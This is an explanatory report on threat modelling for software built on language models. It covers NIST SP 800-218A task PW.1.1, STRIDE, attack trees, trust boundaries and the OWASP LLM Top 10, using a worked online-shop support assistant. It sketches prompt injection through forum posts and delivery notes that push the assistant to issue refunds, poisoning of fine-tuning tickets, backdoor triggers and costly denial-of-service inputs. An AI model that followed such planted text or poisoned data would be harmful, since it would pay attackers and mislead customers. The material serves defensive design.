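# Threat modelling for AI development: poisoned training data, malicious inputs and outputs, and denial of service

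## What threat modelling is and what AI development adds to it

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, while software is still being designed, who might attack it, how they could do so and what its makers will do about it. The resulting threat model is a written account of the system, what an attacker could reach in it and what the team decided about each danger. Engineers at Microsoft did much of the early work on the practice between about 1999 and 2012, for ordinary software. Software that contains an AI model is open to the same attacks and to some new ones. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore lists AI-specific threats for developers to include in their threat modelling.

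Teams do this work early because early changes are easier to make. Once other programs depend on an interface or a file format, changing it forces changes elsewhere, so a team that finds a flaw then has fewer ways to fix it. Threat intelligence tracks what particular attackers are doing now, whereas threat modelling starts from the system and can be done before any attack has happened.

### The four questions

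Adam Shostack, a security consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, reduced the work to four questions, whose wording he refined between 2006 and 2014:

1. What are we working on? (The team describes the system.)
2. What can go wrong? (It looks for threats.)
3. What are we going to do about it? (It picks a response to each threat.)
4. Did we do a good job? (It checks its own work.)

The answer to the first question, "What are we working on?", is a picture of the system that everyone on the team accepts. In *Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2017) gathers an architect, a tester and a security specialist at a whiteboard to argue about how the system works. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) defends the question's exact wording. It argues that a team that asks what it is "building" drifts into analysing the whole product, including finished parts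 that are expensive to change, while "working on" keeps attention on the part that is changing anyway.

The question "What can go wrong?" is worded plainly so that both specialists and executives can answer it. Specialists can spend a long time discussing what counts as a threat, and executives who know exactly which outcomes they fear may drop out of that conversation.

For each problem, the team can then mitigate the risk by adding a control, eliminate it by removing the feature that creates it, transfer it to someone else, such as an insurer, or accept it. Shostack's example of elimination is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. If nobody looks at the pictures again, the burden of protecting them outweighs their use, and the team should stop collecting them. He reckons that 80 to 90 percent of the issues his clients find are fairly straightforward to fix, though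 this is his impression as a consultant and not based on a count.

Part of the last question is mechanical and involves checking whether a diagram exists, whether the team recorded threats and opened a ticket for each one, and whether anyone closed the tickets. The rest requires judging whether the work found the right things with reasonable effort. Shostack suggests asking participants whether they would do it again and whether they would recommend it to colleagues, since a "yes" to the first and a "no" to the second usually points to a fault in the process.

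Shostack says the consensus methods in industry are based on these four questions. The framework is his own, but other people's manuals give his claim some support. *How do we model threats?*, a guide in the developer documentation of the blockchain network Stellar, opens with the same four.

### One small system, three ways of looking at it

A clinic might let patients book appointments on a website. A patient's browser sends a request to the booking program, which writes the appointment into a database and returns a confirmation. Receptionists log in to the same program with broader permissions.

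A data-flow diagram of this system has four kinds of element: outside parties (the patient, the receptionist), processes (the booking program), data stores (the database), and the flows between them. The team then draws a dotted line, called a trust boundary, wherever data arrives from someone it trusts less. The obvious one here runs between the patient's browser and the booking program, because the clinic controls only the program's side.

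After drawing the diagram, the team needs prompts for question two. STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft in 1999, provides six. Each letter stands for a type of threat that breaks one property a secure system should have. The properties and countermeasures in the table follow Shostack.

| Threat | Property it breaks | On the booking site | Usual countermeasures |
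|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Someone logs in as another patient | Passwords, a second login factor |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone changes appointments in the database | Permissions, digital signatures |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (proof of who did what) | A patient denies cancelling, and no record can settle it | Secure logs |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | One patient sees another's appointment | Encryption, permissions |
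| Denial of service | Availability | A script books every free slot | Quotas, filtering |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A patient's account acquires a receptionist's rights | Permissions, input checks |

A team can take one element of the diagram at a time and run through all six letters, or take one letter at a time and apply it to every element. It should write down its assumptions as they come up, such as "only the booking program can reach the database", because everyone may believe an assumption that nobody has checked. In the fifth row, the script that books every slot does harm through the number of its requests. Each request is valid, and the script exploits no bug.

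Attack modelling begins at the other end, with something an attacker wants. Its best-known form is the attack tree, which the cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised in 1999. The goal sits at the root and the branches are ways of reaching it. Suppose the goal is to read another patient's appointments, and suppose the following costs, which are invented. The attacker could take over the patient's email account and reset the password ($200), or bribe a receptionist ($1,000), or break in through a flaw in the booking program, which means both finding the flaw ($2,000) and copying the data unnoticed ($500). Where any one branch will do, the cost of the node is the cost of its cheapest branch. Where the attacker needs every step, the costs add up. So the break-in costs $2,500, and the whole goal costs

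min(200, 1,000, 2,000 + 500) = $200.

If the clinic starts sending a code to the patient's phone before any reset, the first figure rises to $1,500. The cost of reaching the goal rises only to $1,000, because the cheapest way in is now through the receptionist. A team that looked only at the login page would overestimate how much its fix helped.

Attack surface mapping lists every point where an outsider can put something in or get something out. For the clinic, that means the login form, the booking form, the reset link, the receptionists' login, the database's network port, the confirmation emails and the server with last night's backup. The list doesn't explain how any attack works or rank the entries. But it catches things people leave out of diagrams, such as the backup server, which is missing from the description above.

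NIST groups threat modelling, attack modelling and attack surface mapping under the name risk modelling and lets organisations choose among them. The glossary in Booth and colleagues defines none of the three, so this report otherwise uses the terms in their common sense.

### Why a model blurs code and data

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights, often many billions of them. During training, a program runs text through the model, measures how badly the model predicted what came next, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this over an enormous collection of text. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller collection chosen for a purpose. Inference is the use of the finished model, when the weights stay fixed and each input produces an output. A shop that wants a customer-support assistant will typically buy access to a model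 that another company trained, perhaps fine-tune it on the shop's past support conversations, and run inference every time a customer asks something.

In the booking site, programmers write the code and patients supply the data, and security practice has aimed for decades to keep the two apart. If a patient types a database command into the name field, the well-tested remedy is for the program to pass the text to the database through a separate channel, where it can only be a name. Booth and colleagues identify the "blurring of traditional boundaries between system code and system data" as a challenge specific to AI, and this blurring happens at two points.

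Training data shapes a model's behaviour, as code does in other software. A support assistant's answer to a question about refunds depends on its weights, which are learned from examples. Anyone who can alter those examples can change the assistant's behaviour without editing source code, and can do so months before the product exists. A diagram of the running product would not show the tampering, because training ended before launch.

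At inference, the assistant receives the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text. Developers can mark which part is which, and training can make a model more likely to respect the marks, but nothing enforces the separation the way the database's channel does. Because the interface is plain language, an attacker also needs no programming skill to attempt an attack.

These points combine into loops. If the shop fine-tunes its assistant each quarter on recent conversations, customers' messages become training data within three months. Booth and colleagues warn that attackers can manipulate such loops. They add that damage can be hard to find by inspection because some models are too complex to examine thoroughly. The final weights also exist only after training, so a team cannot track their origins as completely as it tracks source code. They advise applying secure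 practices as far as possible and documenting the parts those practices don't cover. A threat modeller can then ask what could go wrong in each of those parts.

### What task PW.1.1 asks for

NIST's general catalogue of good practice is the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), SP 800-218. Version 1.1 came out in February 2022. SP 800-218A, by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, is a supplement that adds notes for AI to the same catalogue. NIST intends it to be used alongside the SSDF.

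Threat modelling falls under the group "Produce Well-Secured Software" (PW). Task PW.1.1, which is the same in the SSDF, is to assess the software's security risk using some form of risk modelling, such as threat modelling, attack modelling or attack surface mapping. The supplement rates this task High, which means NIST considers it critically important for AI model security compared with other tasks, though organisations may set their own priorities. The supplement also adds one recommendation (R1), which is something an organisation should do, and two considerations (C1 and C2), which are things it should think about doing.

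Under R1, developers should bring AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats into their risk modelling. Booth and colleagues give seven examples:

- poisoning of training data, where an attacker plants or alters examples so that the model learns something the attacker wants;
- malicious code or other unwanted content in inputs and outputs;
- denial of service arising from adversarial prompts, that is, inputs that someone has written to exhaust the system;
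- supply chain attacks, which come in through a component from outside, such as a ready-made model or dataset;
- unauthorised disclosure of information;
- theft of the model's weights;
- misconfiguration of data pipelines, the programs that collect and prepare data.

The list mixes different kinds of items. Misconfiguration is a mistake that needs no attacker, supply chain attacks are a route by which several of the others could arrive, and disclosure was already a category in STRIDE. NIST calls the items examples, so the list is open-ended, and nothing suggests that NIST meant it as a taxonomy. A team that only copies the seven has not met the recommendation, which is to include whatever is relevant to its own system.

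C1 is to consider updating the risk model periodically for new versions and derivatives of a model after release. A derivative, such as a copy that a customer has fine-tuned, may behave differently from the original in ways the first analysis did not cover. C2 is to consider checking that the model is not in the critical path of a significant security decision without a human in the loop. If the shop lets its support assistant decide whether a caller has proved her identity and then reset her password, a persuasive message is enough to take over an account. An analyst can easily spot this on a data-flow diagram by following each arrow that leaves the model and checking whether it reaches anything that grants access before it reaches a person.

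The supplement covers sourcing data and designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models. It also covers building a model into other software, so the shop counts even if it trains nothing. Booth and colleagues name three audiences: producers of models, producers of systems that use models, and organisations that acquire those systems. Deployment and operation are out of scope, as are risks other than cybersecurity, such as privacy, bias and intellectual property. For denial of service, a developer should foresee hostile prompts while designing the assistant (PW.1.1), but has to look elsewhere for guidance on monitoring traffic and adjusting limits on a live service. The supplement does include some operational work, since another task is to log and monitor all of a model's inputs and outputs.

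When the model maker, system builder and customer are three different companies, the supplement suggests an agreement that records who performs which task. This matters for threat modelling because each company knows only part of the system. The shop cannot examine the data used to train a model it rents, and the model's maker does not know that the shop has connected the model to a password-reset tool.

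NIST deliberately limited its recommendations to what to do, and has said only that it may add examples of how to do it in a later version. PW.1.1 therefore has no template, no scale for rating threats and no test for when the analysis is complete. Two neighbouring tasks add a little more structure. PW.1.2, which corresponds to Shostack's third question, is to track requirements, risks and design decisions. PW.2.1, which corresponds to his fourth, is to have the design reviewed both by a qualified person who took no part in it and by automated checks. Neither includes advice specific to AI. To get a working method, a team has to combine the seven examples with something like the four questions and a more detailed list of AI threats, such as the one from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common security flaws.

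### Where the guidance stands

NIST wrote SP 800-218A because President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required it to. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page, last updated in April 2026, still lists the publication as final. It has always been voluntary for private organisations.

NIST is still building on SP 800-218A. Its main catalogue of security controls is SP 800-53, which federal agencies must apply and many companies follow by choice. An overlay is a version of that catalogue for one kind of system, and NIST is preparing a set for AI. One of the five proposed use cases is for AI developers, and NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* page describes it as a mapping from the SP 800-53 controls to the practices in SP 800-218A. If NIST finishes that mapping, an organisation that already works to SP 800-53 could reach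 PW.1.1 through controls it knows. NIST changed the project's name from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems on 20 October 2026, after an executive order of 29 September had agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page, the overlays will still draw on SP 800-218A, and earlier publications keep their wording.

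The parent framework is less settled. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025) published a draft revision, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, on 17 December 2025, and NIST planned to release the final text on 31 March 2026. NIST missed that date, and its list of new publications still contained no final version on 19 November 2026. Version 1.1 remains in force.

A team that wants to work ahead will find little about AI in the draft. Its PW.1.1 keeps the same task and gives five examples of how to carry it out: training the developers or bringing in a risk modelling expert, looking harder at high-risk areas such as sensitive data and access control, studying vulnerability reports on earlier software, classifying the data the software will handle, and considering whether to share threat models with customers under controlled disclosure. The last would help the shop, which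 could ask its model supplier for its threat models. None of the five examples mentions poisoning, prompts or weights, so only SP 800-218A covers the AI-specific threats. The numbering can also mislead, because PW.3 covers the integrity of training data in SP 800-218A but is an empty heading in the draft, where its tasks have moved elsewhere.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) and SAFECode, an industry association for software security, also publish a guide to assessing software security that builds on the SSDF. The guide's first edition treats a threat model as the starting point of secure design, and Help Net Security's *How Secure by Design helps developers build secure software* (2026) stresses that teams must maintain the threat model as the software and its use change. In July 2026 CIS and SAFECode (2026) released version 1.1, which adds material on applications that incorporate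 AI.

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, inputs that cause a model to err, and attacks on confidentiality. The article does not mention threat modelling, but a provider could hardly show that it had dealt with those attacks without modelling them. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, so providers should check the current consolidated text for the date. The baseline AI security standard from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, covers threat modelling explicitly. First published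 in 2025 as TS 104 223, it requires developers and system operators to analyse the threats to their systems. Their threat modelling should cover AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning and be reviewed regularly. Because the standard applies to operators as well as developers, it covers the live service, which PW.1.1 leaves out.

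## Mapping the system: data, models, users and trust boundaries

Answering "What are we working on?" takes a diagram. If the software includes a model, a diagram of only the running application leaves out the process that shaped the model's behaviour. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) analyses one company's AI-assisted reporting system using a diagram with 10 processes, 7 data stores and 27 data flows, all part of the live system.

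### The support assistant

The shop's support assistant is the worked example from here on, and all its figures are invented. The shop starts from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, and runs it on rented servers. Every quarter, the shop fine-tunes the model on 50,000 support tickets that its staff have resolved. Any account holder can write a ticket. The assistant also opens one when it cannot resolve a problem, and attaches the conversation. While talking to a customer, the assistant searches the shop's help pages and public forum, looks up the customer's orders and can issue refunds of up to $50.

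It handles 20,000 conversations a day, or about 1.8 million a quarter. Even if every ticket began as a conversation, only about one conversation in 36 would reach the fine-tuning set. But those conversations change the model's weights, and so affect the answers other users get.

### Why the training pipeline goes on the same diagram

A diagram of the live service shows a ticket going from a customer to the ticket store and ending with a member of staff. The quarterly fine-tuning adds a path from the ticket store through training to the new weights, which gives anyone with an account a way to influence other people's conversations.

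Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, call this kind of route a dependency. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, shows it in a figure that places the training environment above the operating environment, with data from operation flowing back into periodic fine-tuning.

Attackers also have reason to target the development environment itself. Ordinary developers can test with made-up records, but training needs real ones, so this environment holds sensitive data, usually with weaker protection than the live service. OWASP AI Exchange's *Development-time threats* adds that data-processing libraries and training frameworks run alongside that data even if they never ship with the product. A malicious library or framework could read the tickets or alter the weights.

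A single diagram can get crowded, and a different team may run the training. Splitting the diagram across two sheets works just as well if the connecting arrows appear on both and the same people review both.

### What to add

Following the data from its origin to its use, the additions are:

- data sources, which for the shop means the ticket system and whatever the model's maker trained on;
- labelling, the step in which people mark examples as good or bad (a staff member who marks a ticket "resolved" is labelling it, even if nobody calls it that);
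- the fine-tuning set, meaning the 50,000 tickets after copying and cleaning;
- the weights, both the downloaded ones and each quarter's new version;
- the model registry, the store from which the live service fetches the approved version;
- prompts, above all the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that the shop puts before every conversation;
- retrieval stores, here a searchable index of help pages and forum posts;
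- tools, here the order lookup and the refund service;
- logs and tickets that return as training data, with an arrow back to the fine-tuning set.

Different people can alter each component, which is why the map shows them separately instead of as one box marked "AI". The retrieval index and the system prompt steer the model's answers as training data does, though they are easy to mistake for configuration. OWASP AI Exchange recommends giving them the same protection as training data.

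Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel count eight kinds of AI asset. System diagrams seldom include two of them, the criteria a team uses to test or monitor a model and the results of that testing and monitoring. A list of the questions the assistant gets wrong, for example, would save an attacker a good deal of work.

The diagram should also record how sensitive each item is. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the US non-profit MITRE, argues that if a model changes after exposure to sensitive information, its owner must treat the model as sensitive too. The shop's tickets contain names and addresses, so the weights fine-tuned on them need protection that the public, downloaded weights did not.

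Some methods give AI assets their own symbols, producing an asset-enriched diagram. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) presents ThreatFinderAI, a drawing tool with 72 such symbols that extracts the assets from the finished diagram and looks up threats to them in public catalogues. The tool's developers advise drawing data collection even for a ready-made model, because data collection is part of the attack surface. Four of the eight methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found in the literature use asset-enriched diagrams, but none of the three methods they tried had symbols for supply-chain parts such as third-party libraries, so a team has to add those by hand. The symbols matter mainly if software will read the diagram, since a plain box labelled "fine-tuning set" is enough for a person.

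Labels on the arrows may help more. *PriMod4AI* (2026), a method for finding privacy threats, records each flow's source, destination, type of data, sensitivity and stage in the AI life cycle. The stage is useful because a ticket can start as a customer record and later become a training example.

### Trust boundaries and the question at each

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of language models sold as online services and drew five trust boundaries around such a service. They run between the caller and the service, between customers who share it, inside the model's input, between customer and provider, and between the provider and its own suppliers. A company that builds an application has to draw more lines, because its model's output reaches tools and its records may return as training data. The shop, which runs its own model, would ask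 these questions:

| Boundary | Question to ask | What crosses it in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and assistant | What can someone with a new account send, and how much of it? | Messages in 20,000 conversations a day |
| Instructions, customer's message and retrieved text, inside the model's input | What is the worst outcome if the model obeys the least trusted text? | All three, as one stream |
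| Outside authors and the retrieval index | Who can write text that turns up in another person's conversation? | Forum posts |
| Model and tools | What does the tool check for itself, and with whose permissions does it act? | Order lookups, refund requests |
| Live service and training | Which outsiders' text becomes training data, and who examines it first? | Resolved tickets |
| Supplier and shop | What shows that these files are the ones the supplier released, and what are we assuming about how it made them? | The base model, software libraries |
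| One customer and another | Can one person's text, data or load affect someone else? | Shared servers and a shared index |

Unlike the other boundaries, the one inside the model's input is not enforced. Zhou and colleagues rank the three kinds of text by privilege, with the developer's instructions at the top and third-party content at the bottom. The boundary is still worth marking, because it shows that any output the model produces after reading a forum post deserves no more trust than the post, and that the check has to come later, where the output reaches a tool.

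Teams easily miss the boundary between the live service and training because the company owns both sides. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends separate storage areas for data from outside, data in preparation, data in training and data collected in operation, each open only to the people who need it. The training program only has to read the dataset, so it doesn't need write access. Booth and colleagues also recommend storing weights apart from training data.

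### Marking the entry points

An ordinary access review identifies who can read or change a data store, which for the ticket store is the support staff. It misses a capability that Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues call "contribute", the ability to add data to something without being able to read it. A customer controls every word of her own ticket but cannot see the other 49,999 in the fine-tuning set. She can only contribute to that set, but for some poisoning attacks that is enough. The team should therefore mark an entry point wherever anyone can add data.

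In the table, "through tickets" means that the text first reaches the model as input and can later reach the fine-tuning set if the conversation ends in a ticket.

| Entry point | Who can write there | Poisoned training data | Malicious code or unwanted content | Denial of service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat message | Any customer | Through tickets | Yes | Yes |
| Support ticket | Any account holder | Yes | Yes, on staff screens | No |
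| Forum post | Anyone who registers | Through tickets | Yes | Yes, if long |
| Delivery note on an order | Any customer | Through tickets | Yes | Yes, if long |
| Help page | Staff editors | Through tickets | Yes, from a hijacked account | Yes, if long |
| "Resolved" mark | Support staff | Yes | No | No |
| Downloaded base model | Its maker, or someone who tampers with the files | Yes | Yes, as code in the files | Possibly |
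| Libraries and training tools | Their maintainers | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Model registry | Developers | Same effect, by swapping the weights | Possibly | Possibly |
| System prompt | Developers | No | Yes | Possibly |

Outsiders can write to four of the ten entry points (chat messages, tickets, forum posts and delivery notes) without breaking into anything. The team has to trace each tool's results back to whoever typed them, because even the order lookup, which is the shop's own program reading the shop's own database, returns a delivery note written by the customer.

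The marks also show how an attacker could combine points of access. A backdoor is behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is in the input. To use one, an attacker must get examples into the training data and later put the trigger into an input. In the shop, one account is enough for both, since its holder can write tickets this quarter and chat messages the next. For denial of service, a long forum post can cost the shop more than a long message. If the search returned the post in 5 percent of conversations, that one post would add to the cost of 1,000 conversations a day.

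### Who is responsible for which part

One organisation can hold more than one of the three roles that Booth and colleagues name. The shop is a system producer and, because it fine-tunes a model, also does part of a model producer's work. If it sold the assistant to other shops, those shops would be acquirers.

If the shop had only called a supplier's model, its map would show the model as an outside party behind a trust boundary. Customers' messages would cross that boundary in readable form, because the model has to process them. The shop could do little to check which model had answered or whether the bill was right. Zhou and colleagues found that a provider's customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against it without its cooperation, so the shop would depend on its contract and on evidence the supplier chose to give. The fine-tuning set, the weights and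 the registry would disappear from the shop's side of the map. According to OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview*, the supplier's customer is still responsible for securing its own prompts, retrieved data, tool permissions, output handling and monitoring. Most of the entry points open to outsiders would therefore stay on the shop's side.

An organisation that fine-tunes a model becomes responsible for the fine-tuning data, the training pipeline, the tests and the decision to release, while the model's maker remains responsible for the original training data. If the organisation also runs the model, as the shop does, it has to patch the servers and provide enough of them. Where a supplier hosts the model and offers fine-tuning as a service, the two share these duties, and the map should show who is responsible for what.

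An organisation that trains from scratch has fewer model suppliers to trust but far more data sources to map, including labelling contractors and public datasets. Some public datasets are lists of web addresses. The content at an address can change after someone has checked it, so the map should include both the list and each site it links to.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues recommend that defenders write down what they assume an attacker could have done to each part outside their control, and why. A record of where the files came from, the producer's reputation, and wide use and study of the model can each justify more trust. The shop might write: "We assume that nobody planted a backdoor in the base model, because its maker is well known and outside researchers have tested it." These reasons can be weak. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* cautions that model cards, the descriptions published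 with models, do not guarantee a model's origin, and Kressel and colleagues think most organisations have little or no way to judge the risk of a model they acquire. Writing down an assumption does not reduce that risk, but it lets the team revisit the assumption when news about the model arrives. Booth and colleagues also recommend checking the integrity and provenance of acquired models, scanning them before use, and documenting which data has no known origin.

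It is best to record responsibility separately for each component. The shop's search may depend on a second model that converts text into numbers for comparison, and that model may come from a different supplier with different terms. In January, NIST (2026) outlined AI overlays that are divided in a similar way. The shop would need at least the overlays for generative AI and for AI agents, because it adapts a generative model and lets it issue refunds.

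### Three mapping errors and how they show later

If the map leaves out the feedback loop, a problem caused by retraining can look like a software bug. Suppose the assistant starts giving a wrong answer about returns just after a quarterly update. The developers find no change in the code or prompts since last week, and restoring the old application doesn't fix the answer, because the cause is in the weights. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on systems with machine learning, describes how someone could exploit such a loop deliberately. To get a harmless picture removed from an image-sharing site, an attacker uploads similar pictures and flags them as violent, hoping that the next version of the moderation model will misjudge the target. Such loops are common in business software. One of the example systems in NIST's outline screens job applicants' CVs and updates its model after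 interviews and hires. With the loop on the map, the team can see that it needs to test after each retraining, as Booth and colleagues recommend, and to keep the previous weights so that it can restore them.

If the team draws the model as a trusted process, the refund service will accept whatever the model sends, as it would from any other program inside the boundary. The accounts department may be the first to notice a problem, because the refund log contains correctly formed requests from the shop's own server, each for $50 or less, which set off no alarm. If a hundred accounts each talked the assistant into one $50 refund a day, the shop would lose $5,000 a day. Individual refunds could also be larger if the $50 limit exists only in the system prompt. The order lookup has the same weakness if it can read every customer's orders and relies on the model to ask for the right one. The team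 can fix both problems by drawing a trust boundary at the model's output and having the tools check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, the amount is within the limit, and the account has not just had a refund. OWASP AI Exchange also advises building access control outside the model.

OWASP AI Exchange calls retrieval "a second, mostly invisible input channel", but retrieved text looks like internal data because it comes from the shop's own index. A team that maps it as internal will test the chat box for hostile instructions, find no problem, and later get complaints from customers who typed nothing unusual. The chat log shows only the question and the strange answer, so nobody can trace the answer to the forum post behind it unless the shop also records which passages the search supplied. Deleting the post may not help, since the index can keep its copy. The team can avoid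 this error by marking each data store according to the least trusted person who can write to it, regardless of who owns the database. The forum index then gets the same mark as the chat box, and it makes sense to keep the help pages in a separate index.

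## Using the OWASP list to ask what can go wrong

With the map drawn, the team can ask Shostack's second question, "What can go wrong?" STRIDE still works for the ordinary parts of the shop's system, but it has no categories specific to a model that learns from customers' tickets. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, publishes the Top 10 for LLM (large language model) Applications, which fills much of that gap. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of AI security experts with the current edition.

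Each of the ten entries covers one category of weakness. OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* has the usual layout, with a definition, five common examples, ten countermeasures and five short attack scenarios. A team can read an entry in a few minutes, so the list is practical to use in a meeting in front of a diagram.

The categories overlap. Suppose someone writes a forum post that instructs the assistant to promise refunds. This is prompt injection, meaning text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction. The post is also in the shop's search index, and OWASP's 2025 definition of poisoning includes the data behind such an index. The entry on vector and embedding weaknesses, which deals with this kind of search, also covers contaminated knowledge bases. The team should record the threat once, under whichever category leads to the most useful countermeasures.

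### Taking the list around the map

OWASP's *Announcing the LLM Top 10 version 1.1 Update* (2023) introduced a diagram that places the risks on a typical application. A team gets more from placing them on its own diagram. For each trust boundary, the team goes through the ten entries and asks whether each weakness could occur there. Most combinations can be dismissed quickly. The table lists the ones that matter most for the shop, using the 2026 numbers.

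| 2026 entry | Where to ask about it | A question for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 Prompt Injection | Inside the model's input | Could a delivery note talk the assistant into a refund? |
| LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure | One customer and another | Could the assistant repeat an address from a ticket used in fine-tuning? |
| LLM03 Excessive Agency | Model and tools | Can the refund tool pay out on any order, or only on the caller's own? |
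| LLM04 Supply Chain | Supplier and shop | Would anyone notice if the downloaded model files had changed? |
| LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning | Live service and training | How many of the 50,000 tickets could one person write? |
| LLM06 Unbounded Consumption | Customer and assistant | What does the most expensive possible conversation cost? |
| LLM07 Misinformation | Model and customer | Who pays if the assistant invents a returns policy? |
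| LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | Customer and assistant | Would it matter if the system prompt appeared on the forum? |
| LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | Outside authors and the retrieval index | Can the search return text that this customer should not see? |
| LLM10 Improper Output Handling | Model and whatever displays or runs its text | Does the ticket screen treat the assistant's words as untrusted? |

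The last row shows that the map is missing a boundary. The shop's list has a line between the model and its tools but none between the model and the staff screen, even though the assistant attaches its conversations to tickets, which staff open in a browser. The team should add that line. An outside list is most useful when it prompts people to revisit their diagram like this, because they are unlikely to notice the omission from the diagram alone.

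In one example from the 2026 edition's prompt injection entry, an attacker plants text in a support ticket or feedback form, and an assistant working for someone with more access reads it and acts with that person's permissions. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, reproduces the passage. This example also fits the shop closely. If the shop's staff use an AI tool to summarise tickets, that tool belongs on the map too, even though customers never see it.

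DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article on a Swiss security site, describes how the 2026 edition sorts its ten entries into three rings. The outer ring contains the ways in, which are prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. The middle ring contains hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses, output handling and excessive agency, which make an attack worse. The centre contains the harms, which are disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation. The rings aren't strict. Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a developer's commentary from Taiwan, points out that an attack can start with a compromised tool, although excessive agency belongs mainly to the middle ring.

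Eric recommends that defenders start with the harm they most need to avoid and work back to how it could happen, which is close to drawing an attack tree. If the shop is most worried about leaking addresses, the team first lists what could put an address into an answer: the order lookup, the search index and the fine-tuned weights. It then asks who can write text that reaches each of them.

The team still has to turn each category into a threat specific enough to act on, because developers can't do anything with "LLM05:2026 applies." A usable entry in the threat register, the team's table of threats, includes a person, an entry point, a path and a harm. For example, "A customer with 20 accounts files 500 tickets in a quarter, 1 percent of the fine-tuning set, all repeating a false returns policy. After the next update the assistant tells other customers that the policy is real." The developers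 can then see several places to intervene, starting with the number of tickets per person.

### Three editions and their numbers

OWASP numbers the entries by rank, so an entry's number changes when its rank does. The threats that NIST's SP 800-218A puts first now have different numbers than in the edition it cites.

| Threat | 2023 edition | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | LLM03 Training Data Poisoning | LLM04 Data and Model Poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning |
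| Malicious content in inputs | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection | LLM01 Prompt Injection |
| Malicious content in outputs | LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10 Improper Output Handling |
| Denial of service | LLM04 Model Denial of Service | LLM10 Unbounded Consumption | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption |

The contents of the categories changed along with their numbers. OWASP (2023) defined denial of service as resource-heavy operations that degrade a service or run up its costs. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* also includes copying a model by collecting its answers and training another model on them, which the 2023 list covered under LLM10, Model Theft. The poisoning category expanded from training data to embeddings in 2025, and to the subversion of fine-tuning in 2026. Output handling now includes terminals that execute control codes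 in a model's text and programs that automatically fetch links from it.

"LLM04" without a year could therefore mean denial of service, poisoning or, in the 2026 edition, the supply chain. LLM05 and LLM10 have also had three meanings each, and only LLM01 has kept the same one throughout. SP 800-218A came out in July 2024, four months before the 2025 edition, and uses the 2023 numbers. A developer who looks up its reference to LLM04 in the current list will find third-party models and libraries instead of hostile prompts that exhaust a service.

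OWASP's own website adds to the confusion, because the address of its page for LLM04:2025, on poisoning, still contains the name of the 2023 entry, model denial of service. Someone who follows an old link for advice on overload can end up reading about training data. A table of security controls from the research organisation RAND lists "LLM04: Model Denial of Service" beside a recommendation to monitor inputs and outputs, without giving the edition. The name identifies the 2023 list, but a team that copied only the number into its own spreadsheet would lose that information.

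Finding the latest edition took some care. OWASP's resource page dates the 2026 edition to 3 August, while the cover shown there gave 4 August. According to Eric, OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 12 August. Confusion between editions is easy to avoid by giving the year and name every time, as in "LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning", and by checking old threat registers for numbers that lack them.

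### How OWASP ranked the 2026 edition

Earlier editions were based on practitioners' votes. For 2026, the vote counted for 75 percent of the ranking and records of real incidents for 25 percent. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told the security company ReversingLabs that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It then built classifiers, which found enough detail to sort 6,639 of the incidents, or 86 percent. The project's leaders gave the incident data the lower weight because "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of people doing the work, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

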